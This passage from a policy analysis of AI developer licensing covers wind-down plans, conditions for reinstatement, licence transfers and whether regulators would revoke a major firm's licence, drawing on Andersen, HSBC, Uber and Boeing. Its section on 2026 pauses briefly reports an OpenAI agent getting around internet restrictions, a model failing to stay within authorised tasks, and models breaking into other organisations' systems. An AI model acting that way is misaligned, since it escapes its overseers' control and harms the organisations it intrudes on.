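| Engineers fine-tune, compress or merge the model | Yes, unless the order provides otherwise |
| After the order, the developer trains a new model largely on the old one's outputs | Yes, unless the order provides otherwise |
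| The developer had finished that new model before the order | Only if the Secretary of Commerce names it |
| An unconnected foreign laboratory trains a model on the outputs | No |
| The developer moves its servers abroad | Yes in law, but enforcement would be hard |

The weakness over subsidiaries comes from the bill's definition of an affiliate, which requires control "through an intermediary." Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. It is probably a drafting error, and the rule about knowing helpers would usually cover the subsidiary anyway. Adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would fix it.

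If the developer moved abroad, American officials could not simply seize its servers, but they might still be able to prosecute its executives. The bill would allow up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order or directed someone else to break it. A licence could also forbid the developer to send model weights abroad without permission. Petrie and colleagues suggest chips that would not operate unless they could confirm they were near a trusted landmark.

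Conduct grounds need a different rule for buyers from the one in Section 8, which deals with models that are dangerous whoever owns them. If Cedar lost its licence for destroying records, an honest company might run the same model without any problem. Cedar's revocation should therefore bind a buyer only until the regulator has approved that buyer.

Former employees should usually be free to work elsewhere. If 40 of Cedar's engineers start a company and take no files with them, the company is not Cedar's successor, and most of the engineers probably had nothing to do with the destroyed logs. The regulator should still check whether Cedar's old owners or managers control the new company.

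### Keeping an essential service running

Under section 188 of the US Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may take over and operate a nuclear plant whose owner has lost the licence, if "public convenience and necessity" requires it. The Commission must first consult the state or federal agency with jurisdiction over the plant. It may operate the plant for as long as the need lasts or until a new licence takes effect, and the owner receives just compensation for the plant's use.

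An AI regulator would struggle to use such a power alone, because it could not run a service for millions of people without the developer's engineers, chips and cloud contracts. It would do better to appoint an outside manager who kept the existing staff. Section 188 applies only after revocation, but hospitals may also need the service during a suspension. Compensating a company that had lost its licence for dishonesty would be unpopular, though the regulator could deduct any unpaid fines.

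Every nuclear licence is also subject to the government's right to take back nuclear material or control a plant in a war or national emergency, so the company has advance notice. The U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* again requires just compensation. If an AI licence set out the custody rules in the same way, the company would have accepted them before any dispute began.

Banking law relies more on preparation. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the FDIC moved its business into a temporary "bridge bank" that kept offering the same products, and suppliers had to keep performing their contracts. Large banks must also file resolution plans, or "living wills". According to the Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plans*, each plan describes a strategy for closing the company quickly and in good order if it fails. The plans have a public part and a confidential part, and the largest and most complex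 banks file one every other year.

In the first rule on living wills, regulators argued that their experience of failed banks and the financial crisis showed the value of planning ahead (Federal Register, 2011). They were judging their own work, but the logic is sound, because nobody can negotiate a backup contract over a weekend. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that a company could face stricter requirements if the regulators jointly found its plan not credible.

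A developer could lose its licence while it still had billions of dollars, which would make an orderly closure easier to pay for than a bank failure. But its customers have no insurance fund like the one that protects bank depositors, so the developer would have to set aside money for the closure in advance.

### A wind-down plan

A developer could file a similar plan with its licence application. It would contain:

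- a list of every place where the company keeps weights, and who can reach them
- the data centres it uses, with a contact at each who can cut its computing power
- the security and safety staff who must stay, and the money to pay them
- the hospitals and public services that depend on its models, with a replacement for each
- contract terms that oblige suppliers to go on working for an outside manager
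- instructions for halting training, stopping agents and preserving logs
- a timetable for each kind of customer.

The timetable might look like this.

| Day | Hospitals | Government users | Ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Service continues on one frozen version of the model | Essential services continue and other uses stop | The company refuses new customers and announces a closing date |
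| 14 | Each hospital confirms its replacement | Each agency confirms its replacement | Agents stop, but people can still use the chatbot |
| 30 | Staff test the replacement beside the old system | Agencies start to switch | Access ends, and customers have 60 days to download their data |
| 90 | Most hospitals have switched | Access ends | Downloads end |
| 180 | Access ends | | |

The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, which suggests that hospitals would also need months. That timetable is suitable if the company lied about an old incident, but if intruders could still alter the model, hospitals would have to move to a backup on the first day.

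The Kill Switch Act could require developers to move services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Anthropic already does something similar with Fable 5, sending blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. If a developer loses its whole licence, it can't offer its older models either, so a customer such as a hospital also needs a contract with a second developer.

If the essential services cost $2 million a day to run, 180 days would cost $360 million. Paying the 200 security and safety staff at the higher rate for the same period would add about $60 million. The total of $420 million is about 2% of $20 billion in revenue, and the developer could keep it in a trust that its other creditors could not claim. A smaller developer could hold less if fewer hospitals relied on it.

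A plan that nobody has tried may not work. The regulator could require a yearly drill in which the hospitals switch to their replacements for a day. If the replacements failed, the regulator could stop the developer from taking on more hospitals until it had fixed the plan.

### Conditions for a return

The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to lift an emergency order once the developer met the criteria stated in the order. A licensing law should set the same rule for suspensions, because otherwise officials could keep adding conditions for a company they disliked.

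By the time the government let Fable 5 return, Anthropic had trained a new safeguard and government researchers had tested it. Anthropic said the safeguard blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Requiring a tested safeguard suits a dispute about what a model can do, but a company suspended for its conduct can meet conditions that need no model evaluation.

| Condition | Evidence | How the company might cheat |
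|---|---|---|
| Independent security audit | The regulator chooses the auditor, who confirms each repair | It shows the auditor only its best-protected servers |
| Replaced managers | Board minutes, closed accounts and share registers | The old managers return as consultants |
| Disclosed records | The files agree with copies held by cloud providers and former staff | It withholds files that nobody else has |
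| Probation | Regular inspections find no repeat of the breach | It behaves well only until probation ends |

Alder, where a thief got in through a contractor's account, would need the audit but not new managers. Birch would need to replace the director who lied. Cedar cannot disclose logs that it has destroyed. If it applied again, it would have to show that none of the people responsible still had any control.

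Probation has to last long enough for inspectors to find a hidden breach. If each monthly inspection had a 20% chance of finding a continuing breach, six inspections would find it with a probability of 74% and twelve with a probability of

> 1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%.

This assumes that each inspection is an independent attempt. If the inspectors look in the same place every month, the later visits add little.

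The company could also return in stages, as Anthropic did when it restored Fable 5 on its own services before restoring it on cloud platforms. A suspended developer might first serve its old customers, then release new models, and start large training runs only after six months without a violation. Inspectors would then have time to find any further violations before the company had another frontier model to protect.

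### Whether a buyer can take over the licence

A sale could keep a useful service running and remove the owners who caused the trouble, but those owners could also use it to keep control through a friendly buyer. Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act addresses this risk for nuclear licences by requiring the Commission's written consent to every transfer. The rule covers indirect transfers through a change of control and involuntary transfers, so a lender that seizes a plant cannot run it without that consent.

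The FRONTIER Act is much weaker here. A large developer would have to update its disclosure statement by the date a frontier model changed owners, so officials might not hear of a sale until the day it happened. An AI licence should require consent before the sale.

The buyer would also need to know what it was getting. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, writing about AI companies in bankruptcy, explain that an AI product can be owned in many ways, and that the form of ownership will affect what happens to it. A bankrupt company may control its own fine-tuned version of a model but not the underlying system. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* adds that a bankruptcy sale might not cancel duties under privacy law, so a buyer might acquire customer data that it could not lawfully use for training.

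Suppose Cedar is worth $50 billion with a licence and $15 billion without one. If the licence passed automatically to a buyer, Cedar's owners could sell for close to $50 billion and would lose little for destroying the logs. The buyer should therefore have to qualify for its own licence. Companies that already held one could then offer the most, and a sale to one of them would leave even fewer competitors. The regulator could help a newcomer compete with their offers by giving it a temporary licence to run Cedar's existing services, but not to train new models, while it applied for a full one.

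## Whether a government would revoke a major firm's licence

Cedar's owners will worry about the terms of a sale only if they believe the regulator would revoke the licence. The threat of revocation may not deter a very large company, because its managers may not expect the regulator to carry it out.

A regulator wants every developer to take the threat of revocation seriously, but revocation cannot undo the harm once a breach has happened. It would immediately impose large losses on customers, employees and investors, while its main benefit, more careful behaviour by other developers, is uncertain and comes later. An official may therefore settle for a fine, and managers who foresee this may take the threat less seriously.

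The larger the developer, the more disruption closing it would cause. If its models run inside hospitals, banks and the armed forces, closing it could disrupt all of them in the same week. If managers conclude that size protects them from losing their licence, they have another reason to grow.

### The weight of the largest developers

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Its annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, and 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. OpenAI's revenue is less certain. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, although Axios had put it near $70 billion in September.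 OpenAI counted more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025.

These companies have also committed to buying large amounts of computing. Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $895 billion, of which about $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). If a regulator stopped all of Anthropic's sales, the company would lose about $220 million a day in revenue and might still owe about $190 million a day for computing. The more than $100 billion it raised through its share sale and a private placement would cover those payments for almost 18 months. A developer that had not recently raised so much might default within weeks.

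If revocation made a major firm default, data-centre owners and their lenders would share the losses. *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, an opinion article by Horowitz against rescuing the industry, cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies and their suppliers financed one another. The deals involved roughly $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt. A government that expected to have to rescue the lenders would hesitate to revoke the licence. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse such rescues. That preparation would also make it easier to threaten revocation.

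Ordinary savers may object too. Before Anthropic's listing, an opinion article in Common Dreams predicted that once pension and index funds held the shares, "a vast investor constituency" would fight any proposal to slow frontier development. It therefore proposed that Congress require a federal licence before any frontier developer could go public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November without such a licence. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index had by then fallen more than 11% since early October. A regulator that revoked a licence in a falling market would probably be blamed for any further fall.

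The government is also a customer. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority in the D.C. Circuit's September ruling took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The judges were considering a developer's restrictions, but a revocation order could stop the same models.

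Rivalry with China gives officials another reason not to revoke a major firm's licence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He runs Anthropic and so has an interest in the matter, but many politicians share his view. The argument is weakest when the licence would be revoked for poor security, because a developer that lets foreign spies copy its models is already helping China and could do so again if it stays open.

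### How likely and how costly

Managers who weigh a threat have to consider both how much the sanction would cost and how often the regulator imposes it. Suppose that revocation would cost a developer all of its value, but the regulator revokes the licence in only 2% of proven cases. A partial suspension would cost 10% of its value, and the regulator imposes one in 50% of proven cases. The average losses are

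> revocation: 100% × 0.02 = 2% of the company's value
>
> partial suspension: 10% × 0.50 = 5% of the company's value.

For a company worth $1.5 trillion, the expected loss is $30 billion from revocation and $75 billion from the milder sanction. The milder sanction deters more because the regulator is much more likely to impose it. Revocation would deter more only if the regulator used it in over 5% of proven cases.

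The result also depends on how much the suspension hurts.

| Chance of revocation (costs 100%) | Chance of suspension | Cost of suspension | Average loss from revocation | Average loss from suspension | Which deters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 10% | 2% | 5% | Suspension |
| 8% | 50% | 10% | 8% | 5% | Revocation |
| 2% | 10% | 10% | 2% | 1% | Revocation |
| 2% | 50% | 4% | 2% | 2% | Neither |
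| 2% | 50% | 1% | 2% | 0.5% | Revocation |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | Suspension |

A 10% loss may be too high an estimate for a suspension. With annual sales of $81 billion, stopping every sale for 72 days would cost about $16 billion, or roughly 1% of $1.5 trillion. A suspension would have to do lasting damage to cost 10%, for example by halting training long enough for competitors to pull ahead. But investors can react more strongly than lost sales would justify. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned in November, although nobody had ordered it to stop selling chips.

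Treating revocation as a 100% loss is also a simplification. Cedar, worth $50 billion with a licence and $15 billion without one, would lose only 70%. Averages may understate how much a small chance of ruin frightens managers who hold most of their wealth in the company's shares.

Developers must also estimate the chance of a sanction from the regulator's past decisions, which makes rare sanctions harder to believe. If a regulator revokes licences in 2% of proven cases, there is an 82% chance that it revokes none in the first ten. Developers could not then tell it from a regulator that would never revoke a licence. If it suspends licences in half of proven cases, the chance that it suspends none in the first ten is about one in 1,000.

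A law can include both sanctions, in which case their average losses add up. With the original numbers, a company that expected suspension in 50% of cases and revocation in a further 2% would face an average loss of 7%. Even if having the milder option led officials to revoke licences in only 0.5% of cases, the total would be 5.5%, well above the 2% from revocation alone.

### Arthur Andersen

The US government effectively closed one of the world's five largest accounting firms in 2002. Arthur Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, and its staff had destroyed Enron documents. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) describes contentious plea negotiations with the Justice Department. When the talks failed, prosecutors charged the firm with one count of obstructing justice. The indictment became public on 14 March, and that day the SEC, which regulates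 American securities markets, approved emergency measures to limit disruption for the companies Andersen audited (SEC, 2002).

A jury convicted Andersen on 15 June. A felony conviction barred a firm from auditing public companies, and Andersen told the regulator it would stop by 31 August, according to an SEC (2002) statement on the verdict. It also planned to surrender its state licences, as Accountancy Age's *Andersen admits end of audit practice* (2002) reported. By the verdict, it had already lost almost 800 of its 2,300 public clients, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Jurors convict Andersen firm of obstruction*. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions had misstated the law, as O’Connell and Patry explain in *Andersen v. U.S*, but by then almost nothing of the firm remained.

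The Andersen case shows that a government can end a major firm for destroying records, which would be a conduct ground in an AI licensing law. But an auditor depends almost entirely on its reputation, so the indictment alone drove Andersen's clients away. An AI developer's customers may care more about how well its model works than about its reputation. The developer would also still have its chips and model weights, whereas Andersen's main assets were staff who could join competitors.

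Four large accounting firms could take over Arthur Andersen's clients, which made closing it less disruptive, but closing a second firm would have left three. In 2005 the Justice Department let KPMG, one of the four, avoid prosecution over illegal tax shelters in return for paying $456 million and accepting a monitor. A regulator that had closed one of five frontier developers might be similarly reluctant to close another.

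Prosecutors increasingly used such agreements after Andersen, often arguing that a conviction could destroy the company. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, disputes this. He found no publicly traded company that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010, and concluded that the Justice Department should prosecute more companies. But prosecutors may have convicted only companies they expected to survive, which would weaken his evidence. His evidence also concerns convictions, and many convicted companies did not need a licence that they would lose if convicted.

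Samuel Buell, a law professor who helped prosecute Andersen, argues that the government must sometimes accept the damage from prosecuting a firm if it cannot reach an orderly settlement. Otherwise, he says in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, there would be "no credible risk of criminal liability for corporations". *Indicting Corporations Revisited* argues that a combination of civil sanctions would have been fairer and more efficient than prosecuting all of Andersen. The two positions are compatible if the civil sanctions are severe and the government uses them often.

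### HSBC and other banks

In December 2012 HSBC admitted that it had failed to maintain an effective programme against money laundering. Drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the bank. HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion, about five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit, and to accept an outside monitor. The Justice Department promised to drop its charges after five years if the bank reformed, and it dropped them in December 2017.

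Since 1992, American law has required the Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, to begin proceedings that can end a national bank's charter if the bank is convicted of money laundering. HSBC never faced such proceedings because it was never convicted. In *Too Big to Jail* (2016), Republican staff of a House committee found that senior Justice Department officials had overruled an internal recommendation to prosecute because they feared that prosecution would harm the financial system.

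Even if a finding of dishonesty automatically started revocation, officials who wanted to spare a developer could avoid making the finding. They might describe a deliberate lie as a reporting error and settle for a fine.

Major banks have pleaded guilty to crimes and kept their charters or licences. In 2014 BNP Paribas admitted breaking American sanctions law, paid almost $9 billion and lost the right to clear certain dollar transactions for a year. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money in 2024, regulators capped the assets of its American banks at $434 billion instead of closing them. Each penalty restricted part of the bank's business, as a ban on new training runs would restrict part of a developer's.

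Banks are an imperfect comparison because one bank's failure may cause depositors to rush to withdraw money from others. If a government closed an AI developer, its customers would probably take their business to competitors. The financial danger would come from the developer's debts, which matter less if it has cash or if other tenants can take over the data centres.

### Uber in London

Transport for London (TfL) twice refused to license Uber because of the company's conduct, but Uber kept operating throughout. In September 2017, when Uber had about 40,000 drivers and 3.5 million users in the city, TfL refused to renew its licence, citing, among other things, how the company reported serious crimes and checked its drivers. The law allowed Uber to continue operating during an appeal. In June 2018 a court granted Uber a 15-month licence after the company admitted that TfL's original decision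 had been right and changed its management and its reporting to the police.

TfL then granted Uber a two-month licence, but refused it a new one again in November 2019. A fault in Uber's systems had let unauthorised drivers put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and make at least 14,000 trips. A court granted Uber an 18-month licence in September 2020, and TfL itself granted one for 30 months in March 2022.

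TfL thus obtained reforms without stopping any rides. Managers took the refusals seriously because a court could have upheld either one. But an AI developer might conclude from this that it could break the rules, lose its licence, reform during the appeal and keep selling throughout.

An AI regulator could close that loophole with an emergency suspension, but only if the danger was continuing. London could also have managed without Uber, because passengers had taxis and other apps. A government may be more reluctant to revoke a major AI developer's licence if it uses the firm's models in military operations or fears falling behind China in AI.

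### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model on 13 March 2019, two days after China did, and lifted the order in November 2020. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software involved in both crashes. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million criminal penalty. In 2024 the government accused Boeing of breaking that agreement. After a judge rejected a plea deal, the two sides reached another settlement, and the judge dismissed the criminal charge in November 2025.

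Boeing kept its approval to build aircraft throughout. It was a major defence contractor and one of only two large makers of passenger jets. The other, Airbus, had orders stretching years ahead, so airlines could not have replaced their Boeing deliveries at any price.

Although the government would not close Boeing, it was willing to impose costly partial sanctions. The grounding cost the company more than $20 billion by most estimates, over 80 times the criminal penalty. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA also limited production of the plane to 38 a month, and it did not raise the limit to 42 until October 2025.

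The Boeing 737 MAX case is less useful for judging whether a government would revoke a licence over misconduct, because the FAA grounded the aircraft over a physical danger and prosecutors handled the deception separately. Boeing kept its approval even after 346 deaths and a proven lie to the regulator. Closing an AI developer might be less disruptive, since customers can often switch models within weeks and a cloud provider could rent the developer's chips to a competitor, whereas Airbus could not have taken over Boeing's factories so easily.

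### The pauses of 2026

Several of the largest AI developers stopped important work in 2026 and survived.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
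| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models | From September, until it was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with no new date reported |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic announced its own that month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported the wider September pause, which came after an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes Anthropic's latest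 delay and an experimental rule that staff must wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successor's capabilities.

Anthropic and OpenAI kept growing. Khaleej Times reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, although the June halt had just taken two of its models offline and the company paused some training in August. The Paypers reports that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

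If a developer claimed at a hearing that a six-week ban on new training would ruin it, the regulator could point out that Anthropic had chosen a delay of that length in the same month it sold shares to the public.

The pauses are much weaker evidence about compulsory suspension. Each company chose what to stop and when, and could restart when it liked. Anthropic said that no security incident had caused its latest delay. A voluntary pause may even reassure customers, while a suspension for lying would show them that the company could not be trusted. Each company also kept its main products on sale, so the pauses do not show how a company would cope with losing its whole licence.

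Public statements suggest that some developers would accept binding limits. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Amodei suggested on 30 November giving the government authority to block training or releases. They report that OpenAI's leaders called the same day for shared limits on how capable AI may become. A company may sincerely support such a law and still fight hard when officials apply it to its own licence. VandeHei and Allen note that 11 weeks after Amodei's first appeal there were "no new laws, no real enforcement."

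*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators have discussed a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power officials would get. Like section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, such a power could not be used against a developer whose only wrongdoing was lying.

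### Making the threat believable

Partial sanctions are the most promising remedy, because regulators have repeatedly imposed them on companies they would not close. From February 2018 to June 2025, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, an American bank with almost $2 trillion in assets, from growing because it had mistreated customers. The bank's customers kept their accounts during that time. An AI regulator could limit the number of chips a developer may use for training. The developer would fall behind its competitors, but customers such as hospitals would still be able to use its existing models.

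Making a sanction automatic can help when officials would otherwise back down, as the fixed deadline in the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act may have done. HSBC's case suggests that the trigger should be an event officials cannot easily avoid recording. For example, a licence could provide that a developer that has not produced its logs ten days after losing a court challenge may not begin new training runs until it does. An inspector would need only the date and the court's order to apply this rule. Automatic revocation would be much riskier, because a court might find a mistake after the firm had closed, as the Supreme Court did in Andersen's case.

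A six-month licence soon ends unless officials decide to renew it, while a five-year licence can continue for years unless they decide to revoke it. The FAA used a mild version of this approach in 2022, when it renewed Boeing's authority to do some of its own safety certification for three years instead of the five Boeing wanted.

Even with short licences, an American official could avoid deciding whether to renew a major firm's licence by leaving the application pending, because the old licence normally stays in force until he decides. Short licences also fit badly with ten-year data-centre contracts. Lenders would charge more if a developer could lose its licence every six months, and smaller companies would find that hardest to afford. A better rule would give developers long licences by default and short ones only after a serious breach.

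A government has less reason to fear closing an AI supplier if it can buy from others. It could require hospitals and federal agencies to keep a second supplier ready, and require developers to support shared standards for connecting software to their models. American regulators took away RKO General's licence for a Boston television station in 1982 for a lack of candour, and another company took over the channel. An AI service is harder to replace quickly, because customers have to retest their software before switching.

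Competition also helps less if every supplier has the same fault. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had models break into other organisations' systems in 2026. If a regulator closed one of them for poor controls, that company's customers might move to another with equally poor controls.

Wind-down plans also make the threat of revocation easier to believe before any breach. A manager who has watched hospitals practise switching to another supplier knows that the regulator could revoke the licence without putting patients at risk.

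An independent regulator might resist political pressure to spare a company. Lau and colleagues report that in November President Trump directly lobbied Nvidia's board to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that the company reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. Nvidia's case did not concern a licence, but a president willing to lobby a company's board might also pressure a regulator.

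Congress could give the regulator's leaders fixed terms and fund the agency through licence fees. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), however, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss the single head of a powerful agency. Legal independence might therefore provide little protection. Even an independent regulator could be timid, or come to depend on the companies for information and future jobs.

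Congress could also make leniency harder to hide. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts usually will not review an agency's decision not to punish someone. A licensing statute could require the regulator to publish its reasons whenever it proves a serious breach but does not suspend the licence, and let courts review those reasons. The regulator might respond by writing better justifications rather than suspending more licences, but competitors, journalists and Congress would at least know that officials had chosen not to suspend.

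### Revoking too readily

A government might be too eager to revoke the licence of a company it disliked. The events of 2026 make this at least as realistic as the fear that it would never act. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk despite the company's size and the military's interest in its models. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News.

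Seventeen former national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision upholding the designation. They warned that the ruling would let this and future administrations "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also feared developers would stop building safeguards the Pentagon might dislike.

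The June halt raised a similar concern. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the United States had shown it was able and willing to stop a frontier model, but had not settled who should make such decisions or what evidence should trigger them.

Political revocation also weakens deterrence. A company's reason to obey the rules depends on how much obedience lowers its risk:

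> value of obeying = cost of revocation × (chance of revocation after a breach − chance without one).

Suppose a company the government likes faces a 1% chance of revocation if it breaks the rules and none if it obeys them, while a company the government dislikes faces chances of 12% and 11%. The disliked company is in much greater danger, but obeying the rules lowers either company's risk by only one percentage point. If winning the president's favour could cut the disliked company's risk from 11% to 1%, it would reduce that risk ten times as much as obeying the rules does. To win that favour, the company might lobby, donate or give the military unrestricted use of its models. Common Dreams supports licensing but warned against letting an administration use a licence to extract that kind of military access.

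Some remedies for a government's reluctance to revoke licences would also make it easier for officials to punish companies they dislike. A six-month licence gives a hostile official two chances a year to refuse renewal, and a tested wind-down plan makes closing a company less disruptive. Partial sanctions tied to fixed events are safer, because a missed deadline would stop training at any company, whether or not the president liked it. An official could still choose which company to ask for its logs, so the law should also require regular inspections of every licensee.
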